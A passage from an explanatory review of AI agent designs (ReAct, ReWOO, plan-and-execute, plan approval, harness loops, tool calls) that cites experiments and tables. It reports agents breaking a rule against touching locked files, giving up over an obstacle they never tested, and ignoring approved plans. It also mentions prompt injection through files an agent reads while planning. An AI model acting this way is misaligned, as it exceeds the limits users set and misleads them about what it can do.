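| Right answer that didn't match the label exactly | 29% | 28% |

Even when chain of thought got the answer right, its reasoning contained something made up in 14% of cases, compared with 6% for ReAct.

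These are shares of each method's failures, but the two methods failed on about the same number of questions, so ReAct made around three times as many reasoning errors. In one kind of error that only ReAct made, the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because they always had the model choose the most probable token. If a search returns nothing new, the most likely continuation may well be the same as before.

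Unhelpful search results also tended to disrupt the model's reasoning, and it had trouble recovering. Access to outside facts therefore largely solved one problem but made another worse, because the model now had to fit whatever the tool returned into its reasoning.

The two methods failed in different ways, so combining them made sense. One combination switched from ReAct to voting if ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever. The other started with voting and switched to ReAct if the most common answer got fewer than half the votes, a sign that the model might lack the relevant facts. Both needed only three to five chains to match what voting alone achieved with 21.

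### Results on household tasks and shopping

ReAct's advantage was much larger on tasks with many steps. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to reach the goal. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

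Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games and 500 shopping requests:

| Method | ALFWorld (% completed) | WebShop (% completed) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 71 | 40.0 |
| Imitation of human or expert runs | 37 | 29.1 |

The imitation method for ALFWorld trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, while ReAct used two examples in its prompt. On WebShop, ReAct used one example. Human experts completed 59.6% of the WebShop shopping requests.

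Without thoughts, the ALFWorld agent often failed to break a goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done. Yao and colleagues also tried thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, limited to restating the current goal and its next part. The best of these prompts reached a success rate of 53%. Agents using this style often misjudged when a part was finished or didn't know where to look for an object.

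The ALFWorld figures in the table are for the best prompts. Yao and colleagues made six prompts for each task type from different pairs of example runs, and ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71%, with an average of 57%. Even ReAct's lowest rate was above the highest rate for actions only. But changing the examples shifted ReAct's success rate by up to 23 points, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered as well as the thoughts.

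### Editing a thought in the middle of a run

A thought is text in the context, so a person can edit it. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this on an ALFWorld game in which the agent had to find a keychain. The thought at step 17 contained a made-up claim, and the run failed. When a person deleted the claim and added hints to the thought at step 23, the agent's later thoughts and actions followed the edits, and it completed the task.

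In a blog post about the method, Yao and Cao (2022) present this as a new way for people and machines to work together, in which the person edits two thoughts instead of typing dozens of actions. But this was only one game, and the person added hints as well as removing the mistake, so the result doesn't show how often such edits work or whether an ordinary user would spot the faulty sentence.

Editing a thought can still correct a mistake in the context that every later step starts from, whereas rejecting an action leaves the mistake there. Suppose the hotel agent wrongly writes that the £150 limit applies only to the new charge, and then asks to book the room with breakfast. If the user only rejects the booking, the wrong sentence stays in the context and can affect the next attempt.

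However, one correction may not be enough. *Deep Interaction* (2026), which lets people edit reasoning models' chains of thought, describes how flawed chains often start correctly, go wrong in the middle, and then carry the error into later steps that might otherwise have been fine. Editing the middle leaves those later steps in place unless the user deletes them too.

Another model can also edit the agent's thoughts and actions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained one to read each thought and action before the action runs. If it labels the pair as unproductive, it replaces both, and only the replacement enters the history. Across six tests of search, terminal use and programming, this raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative, depending on the agent. Replacing the thought also worked better than giving the agent a hint and letting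 it try again. The editing model is still far from perfect at classifying steps as critical, exploratory or unproductive. It scored 70.5% out of a possible 100%, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model.

### The critique by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati

In the original experiments, prompts with thoughts did better than prompts without them. The experiments did not show whether the improvement came from the thoughts' content, their placement, or the close similarity between the examples and the task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations on ALFWorld.

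They changed only the examples in the prompt. In one version, they moved all the reasoning to the start of each example, before the first action. In another, they replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, general advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms, and used examples of a different type of task, such as examining an object when the task was to put one somewhere. The table gives the percentage of games completed.

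| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example of a different task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

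All three OpenAI models did better with the reasoning at the start than with standard ReAct, and a placebo made little difference or helped. When neither example matched the type of task, every model failed almost completely. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly imitating the examples and the apparent reasoning contributed little.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the final version of the critique, added a test without thoughts. A later release of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the games with actions only and 26.7% with ReAct. Claude Opus did better with ReAct, completing 56.6% of the games compared with 43.3% with actions only.

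One run in the final version shows how a thought can cause a failure. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil and went to an empty shelf, but then wrote that it needed to find another shelf because this one was empty. It went on like this until the run failed. When the reasoning came at the start, the agent completed the task.

This is strong evidence that ReAct prompts didn't give the models of the time a general ability to plan, but weaker evidence that thoughts are not useful. The model still reasons when its reasoning comes at the start, and Bhambri and colleagues note that they could move it there only because nothing in ALFWorld changes unless the agent changes it. A hotel agent can't finish its reasoning before it acts, because it doesn't yet know Friday's prices.

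The two strongest models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, also played only 60 games per prompt, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The drop for Claude Opus from 56.6% to 50.0% could easily be chance, but its drop to 30.0% with placebo thoughts probably isn't, so the content of the thoughts does seem to have mattered for that model.

The collapse with mismatched examples may also have a simpler cause. Different task types share at most 80% of their actions, so some prompts may have left out a command that the model needed and had no other way to learn. Formatting could also outweigh every other factor. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it kept adding explanations where the game accepted only a bare command.

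The WebShop results don't settle the question either. Bhambri and colleagues got success rates of 8% or less with every prompt, including standard ReAct, which reached 40% in the original paper. They attribute the difference to their random choice of shopping requests, which may have been less similar to the examples.

### Later tests

An early rerun of ReAct with open models, *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), had trouble matching the original results. The best of its eight small models completed 40% of ALFWorld games. Agents sometimes searched the same places again instead of trying new ones.

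The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues is more directly relevant to the critique because it compared four ways of using thoughts on the same 134 games. In one, the agent wrote a plan at the first step and then only acted. In another, called ReflAct, each thought described the agent's current situation in relation to its goal, instead of just naming the next action. For example, the agent would write that it was at cabinet 2 and had found the spray bottle it needed to put on the toilet.

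| Thoughts | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 53.7 | 21.6 |
| A plan at the start | 85.8 | 81.3 | 30.6 |
| ReAct | 85.1 | 81.3 | 29.1 |
| ReflAct | 93.3 | 83.6 | 60.5 |

Kim and colleagues found that thoughts helped all three models, contrary to the critique's results for GPT-4. But a plan at the start did as well as ReAct, which supports the critique's claim that alternating isn't what helps in ALFWorld. GPT-4o, which had scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' tests, completed 85.1% of the games with ReAct, so the zero reflected its formatting more than its ability. Even with GPT-4o, the agent lost some games with thoughts that it won without them.

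ReflAct's advantage may not carry over to other settings. *MetaAct* (2026) reran ReflAct with a different model on ScienceWorld, a text game with simple science tasks. ReflAct and ReAct each completed 3 of 60 tasks, although ReflAct earned somewhat more partial credit. Better thoughts didn't stop the agent from making a certain irreversible mistake. A variant that constrained the actions themselves completed 18 tasks.

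In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested the placebo result more directly, on newer models. They gave two small Qwen models files to archive and a rule never to touch a locked one. Messages occasionally announced that a file's lock had switched without giving its new state, which the agent had to work out from the history. They then stopped the agent at several hundred points and varied what came just before its next command. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule.

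| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82% | 40% |
| A correct list of which files are locked | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Here, a placebo did not help. Even a correct list of the locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning also connects the facts to what the agent may do. The results probably differ from those in the 2024 critique because these models had learned to reason in training, and because the right command depended on a fact that the agent had to work out at that moment. In ALFWorld, by contrast, an agent can get quite far without much thought by going through the cupboards one by one.

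The thoughts could also override the evidence. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning from a version of the run in which a file was unlocked, the model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases even though it was actually locked, which it never did with its own reasoning. But changing only the sentences about the lock changed the action in one case. Correcting a fact in a thought may therefore have no effect if the old plan still follows it, so anyone who edits a thought should check its conclusion too.

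Other experiments with inserted reasoning mostly gave similar results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent given most of the reasoning from a different decision chose the action that matched that reasoning 68.9% of the time. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model followed a plausible but wrong argument in 81.75% of ALFWorld choices, and special training cut this to 28.25%. But in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), changing "grasp" to "release" in a robot controller's reasoning shifted the gripper's approach by only 0.1 millimetres on average. So an agent's actions don't always depend much on the thoughts it writes before them.

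### When thoughts are worth the cost

Thoughts take time to generate, and some make the agent perform worse. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a small web agent trained to write ReAct-style thoughts scored 4.0 points lower than one trained without them and took seven times as long. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking before each action helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 plan in simulated physical environments but lowered their success at precise movements.

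*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that reasoned instead of taking an action they needed to take. One agent worked through a calculation in its reasoning without calling the code tool and got it wrong. Another concluded that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without trying to open it.

Thoughts can be worth their cost on puzzles that require more reasoning. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed the scratchpad from an agent that solves visual pattern puzzles. The agent's success rate fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, while its costs fell by 32%.

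### From a prompt to trained behaviour

The original paper already used training on ReAct runs to make models depend less on examples in the prompt. Before this training, smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with a ReAct prompt than with any of the other basic methods. After Yao and colleagues trained them on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method for both. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the untrained 62-billion-parameter model with every prompt they tried.

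Developers now build the alternation into some models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that switches between thinking and using tools, and keeps its earlier thoughts in the context. Its developers report that keeping them improved results, especially in long search and programming tasks. Mouseli and Moayedi found a roughly similar pattern with Qwen3-8B, where keeping old thoughts helped little in runs of eight turns, but in runs of sixteen cut the share of rule-breaking commands from about 4.8% to 1.7%. Old thoughts can go out of date, so the model still needs new ones.

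Researchers still use ReAct as a baseline, though often in a different form. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the model requests actions through structured tool calls, whereas in early versions a program extracted them from ordinary text. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) describes the cycle in a few lines. It requires exactly one thought and one action per reply and forbids the model from planning several steps ahead.

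## Planning before acting and revising the plan

A ReAct agent chooses one action at a time and can depart from any plan in its first thought. An agent can instead write out all the steps before carrying them out. This usually takes fewer model calls and lets the user read the plan before the agent acts, but the agent has to predict what the tools will return.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Runs of the model |
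|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The task and everything so far | One action | One per action |
| Plan-and-solve prompting | The task | A plan, then a full solution | One or two |
| Planner and executor | The task for the planner, one step for the executor | A list of steps, then a result for each | One for the plan, then none to several per step |
| ReWOO | The task and the list of tools | Every tool call, then an answer | Two |
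| Replanning after a failure | The task, then the results so far | The remaining steps | One for the plan, plus one per failure |

### Plan-and-solve prompting

Plan-and-solve prompting (2023) is a variant of "Let's think step by step" that tells the model to write a plan before it solves the problem. It uses no tools. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tried a version of it on 40 solvable puzzles, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning patients to hospital beds. The model first wrote 4 to 10 subgoals. In a second run, it wrote the full list of actions, and a program checked the list against the puzzle's rules.

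Making a plan first raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45.0% to 65.0%, but used about twice as many tokens. It made little difference for two smaller models. An ordinary step-by-step prompt worked about as well (77.5% and 62.5% for the two larger models), so the separate plan probably added little. The test used only 40 puzzles, and none of these gains is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models were also older ones without built-in reasoning, chosen because reasoning models already do part of this unprompted.

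Most of the failed solutions contained an action that was impossible at that point, such as sending traffic to a server that was already full. Nothing runs until the solution is complete, so the model gets no error messages before then.

### A separate planner and executor

When a task requires tools, separate components can plan and execute it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a planner that splits the task into subtasks and a ReAct-style agent, the executor, that carries out each one. The executor can get the plan and short summaries of earlier subtasks instead of the full history, which keeps its context short.

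The executor can also be much simpler. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) mentions a plain loop that calls ready-made functions, and a small model that turns each step into a tool call. Both need little compute, but a plain loop can only report an error when a web page is missing. A ReAct executor can try another page, but this again requires running the model for every action.

Models may need training before planning first helps them. In *HiPER* (2026), a small Qwen model completed 8.3% of ALFWorld's household tasks with a ReAct prompt and only 2.9% when told to plan and then execute. After reinforcement learning, planning scored higher than ReAct, by 13.1 points with one training method and 4.4 with another.

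### Tool calls fixed before any result arrives

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, went furthest in separating planning from acting. The name is short for "reasoning without observation". A planner writes every tool call before any of them runs, with placeholders for results that don't exist yet. A worker then runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. For the hotel booking, the plan might look like this:

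```
#E1 = find_booking(guest="A. Shah")
#E2 = search_rooms(hotel=#E1, night="Friday")
#E3 = hold_room(room=#E2)
#E4 = change_booking(room=#E3)
```

The savings come from not rereading the same text. Let F be the number of tokens in the instructions, examples and question, and let s be the number that each step adds. Over k steps, a ReAct agent reads

kF + s × k(k − 1)/2

tokens, because every run starts again from the top. ReWOO reads roughly 2F + ks. If F is 1,000 and s is 200, ten steps cost ReAct 19,000 input tokens and ReWOO 4,000. (Many providers now charge less for text that a model has just processed, so the difference in money is smaller.)

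With GPT-3.5 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly using an average of 1,986 tokens, while ReAct answered 40.8% correctly using 9,795. ReWOO's slight lead is surprising because it doesn't revise its plan based on what it finds, so Xu and colleagues read 100 failed runs of each. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's runs and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often alternated between two failing tools until it ran out of context.

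ReWOO failed when its plans made wrong assumptions about what a tool would return. For example, some plans looked up a person on Wikipedia and then extracted the person's age from the result, even when the page didn't give an age. The model doesn't run between the two calls, so it can't look elsewhere. The method is impractical in ALFWorld, where a planner asked to put a vase in a safe would have to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room because it can't know where the vase is.

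### Replanning, and how it compares with going step by step

An obvious repair is to run the plan until a step fails, then give the planner the results so far and ask for the remaining steps. At that moment the planner has the same information as a ReAct agent would. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested whether looking at the results only after a failure is enough. Their agents answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. Both versions had the same tools and examples, and almost the same prompt, which asked either for the entire plan or for one action at a time. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

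| Question set | Correct, whole plan (%) | Correct, step by step (%) | Input tokens, whole plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 90.1 | 91.2 | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA | 80.4 | 78.2 | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| WebQSP | 77.1 | 75.9 | 5,887 | 21,781 |
| GraphQ | 70.4 | 70.2 | 13,725 | 27,189 |
| HotpotQA, combined questions | 60.5 | 59.3 | 29,062 | 51,442 |

Accuracy was practically the same whether the agent planned first or worked step by step, but planning first used only between about a half and a fifth as much input. Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder for both versions, to about the same degree. With Gemini-3-Flash, planning first scored 15.4 points higher on GrailQA and 17.2 points higher on GraphQ, partly because the step-by-step agent repeated calls. It did so on 35.8% of the GraphQ questions, while the planning agent never did. But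 a Qwen model scored 9.8 points higher on HotpotQA when it worked step by step.

Lookup tasks are forgiving because a wrong search only wastes some tokens, whereas a wrong booking costs money. The experiment also counted a tool call as a failure only when it returned no valid result, so a valid result that ruined the plan would not have triggered a new one.

Mistakes had much worse consequences in the puzzles of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where one impossible action ended the run. The best success rate was 77.5% for complete plans and 40.0% for agents that acted step by step. In principle, the step-by-step agents could have matched the higher rate by reading the task, writing a complete plan and carrying it out. They could also check the current state at any time, and the prompt advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. However, these puzzles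 favour planning because their rules and starting positions are fully known and nothing unexpected happens.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent setups on tasks where the agent changes its environment: ALFWorld, repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and errands on simulated websites (WebArena). The "revised plan" agent could change the remaining steps after each result. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

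| Tasks | Model | ReAct | ReAct with a plan in its prompt | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
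| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Revising the plan helped every model in ALFWorld, where the agent has to find things. In the other two settings it was as likely to hurt as to help, and on WebArena the DeepSeek model did best without either kind of planning executor. The ReAct scores for ALFWorld look low compared with GPT-4o's in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, so the advantage of planning may come partly from the set-up. Which approach is better probably depends on how much the agent can know before it starts.

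### A plan in the prompt is only advice

Giving a ReAct agent a plan to follow made little difference in most rows of that table, partly because the agents often didn't follow it. Oota and colleagues counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its steps in order, with any other actions in between. Depending on the model, agents kept the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and a fourth test, Mind2Web. In ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. The measure is rough, since two people who judged the same runs by hand often disagreed with each other too.

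*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose instructions contained a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it, and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. The agent fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps made the agent follow it more closely and improved results. A poor plan produced worse results than no plan. Even adding a sensible step, such as running the existing tests before starting, could lower the success rate if it didn't fit the way the model normally worked.

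A harness can enforce an approved plan by giving the agent one step at a time or by blocking tool calls that go beyond the plan.

### Editing the plan before it runs

When a plan is a list of short sentences, a user can edit it like any other text. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype, around this idea, which they call co-planning. A coordinating agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then shows a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the component that will do it, such as a web browser or a code writer. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or request a new plan. No step runs until the user accepts the plan.

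Suppose someone asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and it plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can correct that step in a few seconds, which is less trouble than finding out after the purchase.

During the run, the coordinating agent tracks the current step and repeatedly assesses whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the system replans and needs the user's approval for the new version. A separate check on individual actions still applies after the user accepts the plan.

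Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human involvement on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and calculation. Language models played the user, commenting on the plan, helping when the agent asked, and supplying an answer if the agent had none.

| Who worked on the task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone, running on GPT-4o | 30.3 |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6 |
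| With a simulated user running on GPT-4o that had a human-written solution plan | 51.9 |

The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the first simulated user and 10% with the second. These figures don't isolate the effect of reviewing the plan, because the second simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. If all of those answers were right, they would account for most of the 21.6-point gain. The experiment also provides little evidence about real users, who seldom have a written solution in front of them.

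Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans, usually to add a preference, and several said that correcting a plan was easy. Five found the plans wordy or thought the steps contained too much. Three complained that the agent hadn't applied their changes, and three were annoyed at having to approve a new plan they had just asked for.

To fix a plan, a user has to spot what is wrong with it, which seems to be hard. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people who supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, found that plausible-looking plans easily led them to misplace their trust. A plan can read well and still rest on a wrong guess about the environment, such as what is in a cupboard. When Oota and colleagues had a language model grade ALFWorld plans for quality, the grades hardly predicted which tasks would succeed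 (the correlation was never above 0.19).

### Plan modes in coding agents

Coding agents reduce guesswork by examining the code before they plan. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the agent is supposed to read files and search the code without changing anything. It then presents a plan, which the user can approve or send back with comments. The agent starts editing only after the user approves the plan.

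This combines the two approaches. The agent reads files one at a time, because each file determines which one to open next, but plans all its changes together. It can also look in the drawers before it makes a plan, which avoids ReWOO's problem with the vase.

As with the hotel payment, the restriction is reliable only if the harness enforces it, here by refusing every call that would change a file. Reading files still carries some risk, because a file can contain a prompt injection that influences the plan.

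Approving a plan also has different effects in different settings. The user may still have to confirm each edit, or may have allowed the agent to make all of them without asking. In the second case, approving the plan authorises edits that the user has not seen.

### What the hotel user has approved when the room costs £170

Suppose the hotel agent presents its plan before searching. It will look up the booking, search the Station Hotel for Friday, hold the cheapest room that keeps the total within £150, and ask before paying. The user approves, but the search then finds only one room, at £170. With the £15 fee, the total is £185, of which the user has already paid £120.

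| Possible next action | Does the approval cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hold the £170 room | No. The plan allows a hold only if the total is within £150. |
| Change the booking and charge £65 | No. The total is £35 over the limit, and the plan requires a separate approval for payment anyway. |
| Search other hotels for Friday | The plan doesn't mention it, but a search commits the user to nothing. |
| Cancel Thursday and book a different hotel | No. The user agreed to move a booking, not to give it up. |

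The harness has to compare the total of the payments with the £150 limit, because checking each payment separately would allow the £65 charge.

In the ReWOO-style plan above, the £170 room goes straight from the search into the hold because no model runs in between, and only a confirmation point before payment would stop the booking. An agent that replans after errors would also carry on, because the search worked. An agent that reads each result can notice the problem, but it may not conclude that the only correct plan is to stop and tell the user that nothing fits. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable puzzles in their tests, and the systems recognised them as unsolvable in just 32 of 360 attempts. In most of the other attempts, the systems tried something anyway. Newer models may well do better.

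The user could then raise the limit, keep Thursday or try another hotel, and any of these would need a new plan and a new approval. It would have been simpler to search before asking for approval, as a coding agent does in plan mode, because looking up a price changes nothing. The plan would then have included the room and the £185. The hotel could still raise its price between approval and payment, so the harness should check the final total against the one the user saw.

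## How current agents call tools and read the results

The first ReAct agents wrote their actions as ordinary text, and a program searched that text for a command such as `search[High Plains]`. If the model wrapped the command in an explanation, the program could miss it, which is why GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the ReAct loop as the standard design for agents that rely on prompting. Current agents still run this loop, but developers train the models to request tools in a fixed format, so the prompt needs no examples of it.

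Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an intermediate stage, an early format in which developers wrote the tool definitions into the prompt itself. Anthropic then replaced it with a structured format that it considered more reliable. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *How tool use works* recommends a structured tool call whenever a developer would otherwise write code to extract a decision from the model's prose.

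### The messages behind one tool call

For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a short description and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types. The model gets this information but not the program behind the tool. To look for a room on Friday, the hotel agent would produce something like this:

```
{"id": "call_2",
 "name": "search_rooms",
 "arguments": {"hotel": "Station Hotel", "night": "Friday"}}
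```

Field names vary between providers, but the sequence is much the same:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the model its instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. |
| 2 | The model writes some reasoning and the tool call, then stops with a signal that it needs a result. |
| 3 | The harness checks whether it may run the call, and runs it. |
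| 4 | The harness sends the conversation again, with the model's output and a result labelled `call_2` at the end. |
| 5 | The model reasons about the result, then makes another call or writes to the user. |

The label matches each result to its call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. This matters because one reply can contain several calls. The schema controls only the form of a call, so a search for the wrong night can still be valid.

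Training can also cover particular tools. Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for a few common tools, such as those for running commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that a developer defines, and recovers better when they fail.

Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's servers instead of in the developer's harness. The provider then runs its own loop, and the model may search several times before the developer's program gets anything back. A confirmation point in the harness can't interrupt those searches.

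### The harness loop

In outline, a current harness does this:

```
messages = instructions + tool descriptions + user request
rounds = 0
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    messages = messages + reply
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply and the reason it stopped
    if rounds == max_rounds or cost >= max_cost:
        return "stopped at a limit"
    for each call in reply:
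        if allowed(call):
            result = run(call)       # may be an error message
        else:
            result = "call rejected"
        messages = messages + result, labelled with call.id
    rounds = rounds + 1
    if messages are too long:
        messages = compact(messages)
```

The function `allowed` may apply a fixed rule or wait for the user to decide. The loop continues after a rejection. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude receives the rejection as if it were the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. If the user objected to the goal itself, they won't want Claude to try a different approach, so it helps to include the reason for the rejection.

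Anthropic's software kit for building agents sets no limit on rounds or spending by default, so an agent with an open-ended task like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. The developer also has to check why the model stopped, since it may have finished, declined the request or reached its output limit. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model can use up its whole allowance on reasoning before it writes anything visible, so the developer pays but gets no answer. A harness that treats every reply without a tool call as a success would report the unfinished task as complete.

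### Reasoning between tool calls

A reasoning model can reason only before its first tool call, or also after each result. The second pattern, called interleaved thinking, is essentially ReAct without the hand-written examples. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares the two on the question of whether selling 150 units at $50 each would bring in more than a company's average month. In both cases, the model calls a calculator, which returns $7,500, and then a database, which returns $5,200. The answer is the same here, but reasoning after each result would matter if the database returned a figure for the wrong month.

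The harness can then keep the reasoning in the context or drop it. If H is the history before a step, r the reasoning, a the action and o the observation, the two options are

kept: H′ = H + r + a + o

dropped: H′ = H + a + o.

If the harness drops the reasoning, the model can see that it held the room without breakfast, but has to work out again why. Providers therefore treat a run of tool calls differently from a new message by the user:

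| Model | During a run of tool calls | After the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) | Keeps its reasoning | Drops it |
| OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 | Keep it | Drop it by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Keeps it | Keeps it by default |
| MiniMax-M2 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The rule for gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the rationale for the older hosted models. Those models had learned to answer well without their reasoning from earlier exchanges, but a tool call interrupts an answer, so the model needs its reasoning back along with the result. Anthropic's *Thinking* similarly tells developers to return Claude's reasoning complete and unmodified with each tool result.

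Developers can set how much the model reasons, usually on a scale from "low" to "max". Lower settings make an agent faster and cheaper, and suit jobs like listing files. On some OpenAI models, developers can also choose whether reasoning from earlier exchanges stays in the context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off reasoning at the start, though the model still writes short progress updates between tool calls.

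Developers can't edit Claude's thoughts the way Yao and colleagues edited an agent's thoughts in the keychain game, because they receive Claude's reasoning encrypted, with at most a summary by a different model. With Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request also fails if anything before a block of reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees to have that reasoning removed. Anthropic introduced the rule in 2026 to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. A user who spots a mistake now has to correct it in a new message, with the old reasoning still in the context.

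### Whether the extra reasoning helps

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems with a tool that runs code. One version wrote thoughts between calls and the other didn't. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over eight attempts:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thoughts | 15.0 | 14.2 | 65.6 |
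| With thoughts between calls | 38.3 | 25.8 | 70.4 |

Keeping earlier thoughts in the context raised the AIME 2025 score again, to 30.0%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is little more than one problem, but scores also rose on the other six tests. The experiment compared runs with thoughts to runs without them, so it does not show whether reasoning after each result works better than reasoning at length before the first call.

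Reasoning also seems to make individual tool calls better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that when trained agents reasoned at length and made fewer calls, over 70% of their calls succeeded, while agents that made quick, frequent calls succeeded much less often. This is a correlation, and agents that make fewer calls may skip the difficult ones. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off sometimes writes a tool call as plain text, which brings back the problem that structured calls solved.

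The results are worse for agents that deal with customers. Anthropic has recommended a "think" tool, which only adds a private note to the agent's context. It suggests the tool for long chains of tool calls and for settings with many rules. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) made five models use such a tool before every step in simulated customer service. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with the tool.

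| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
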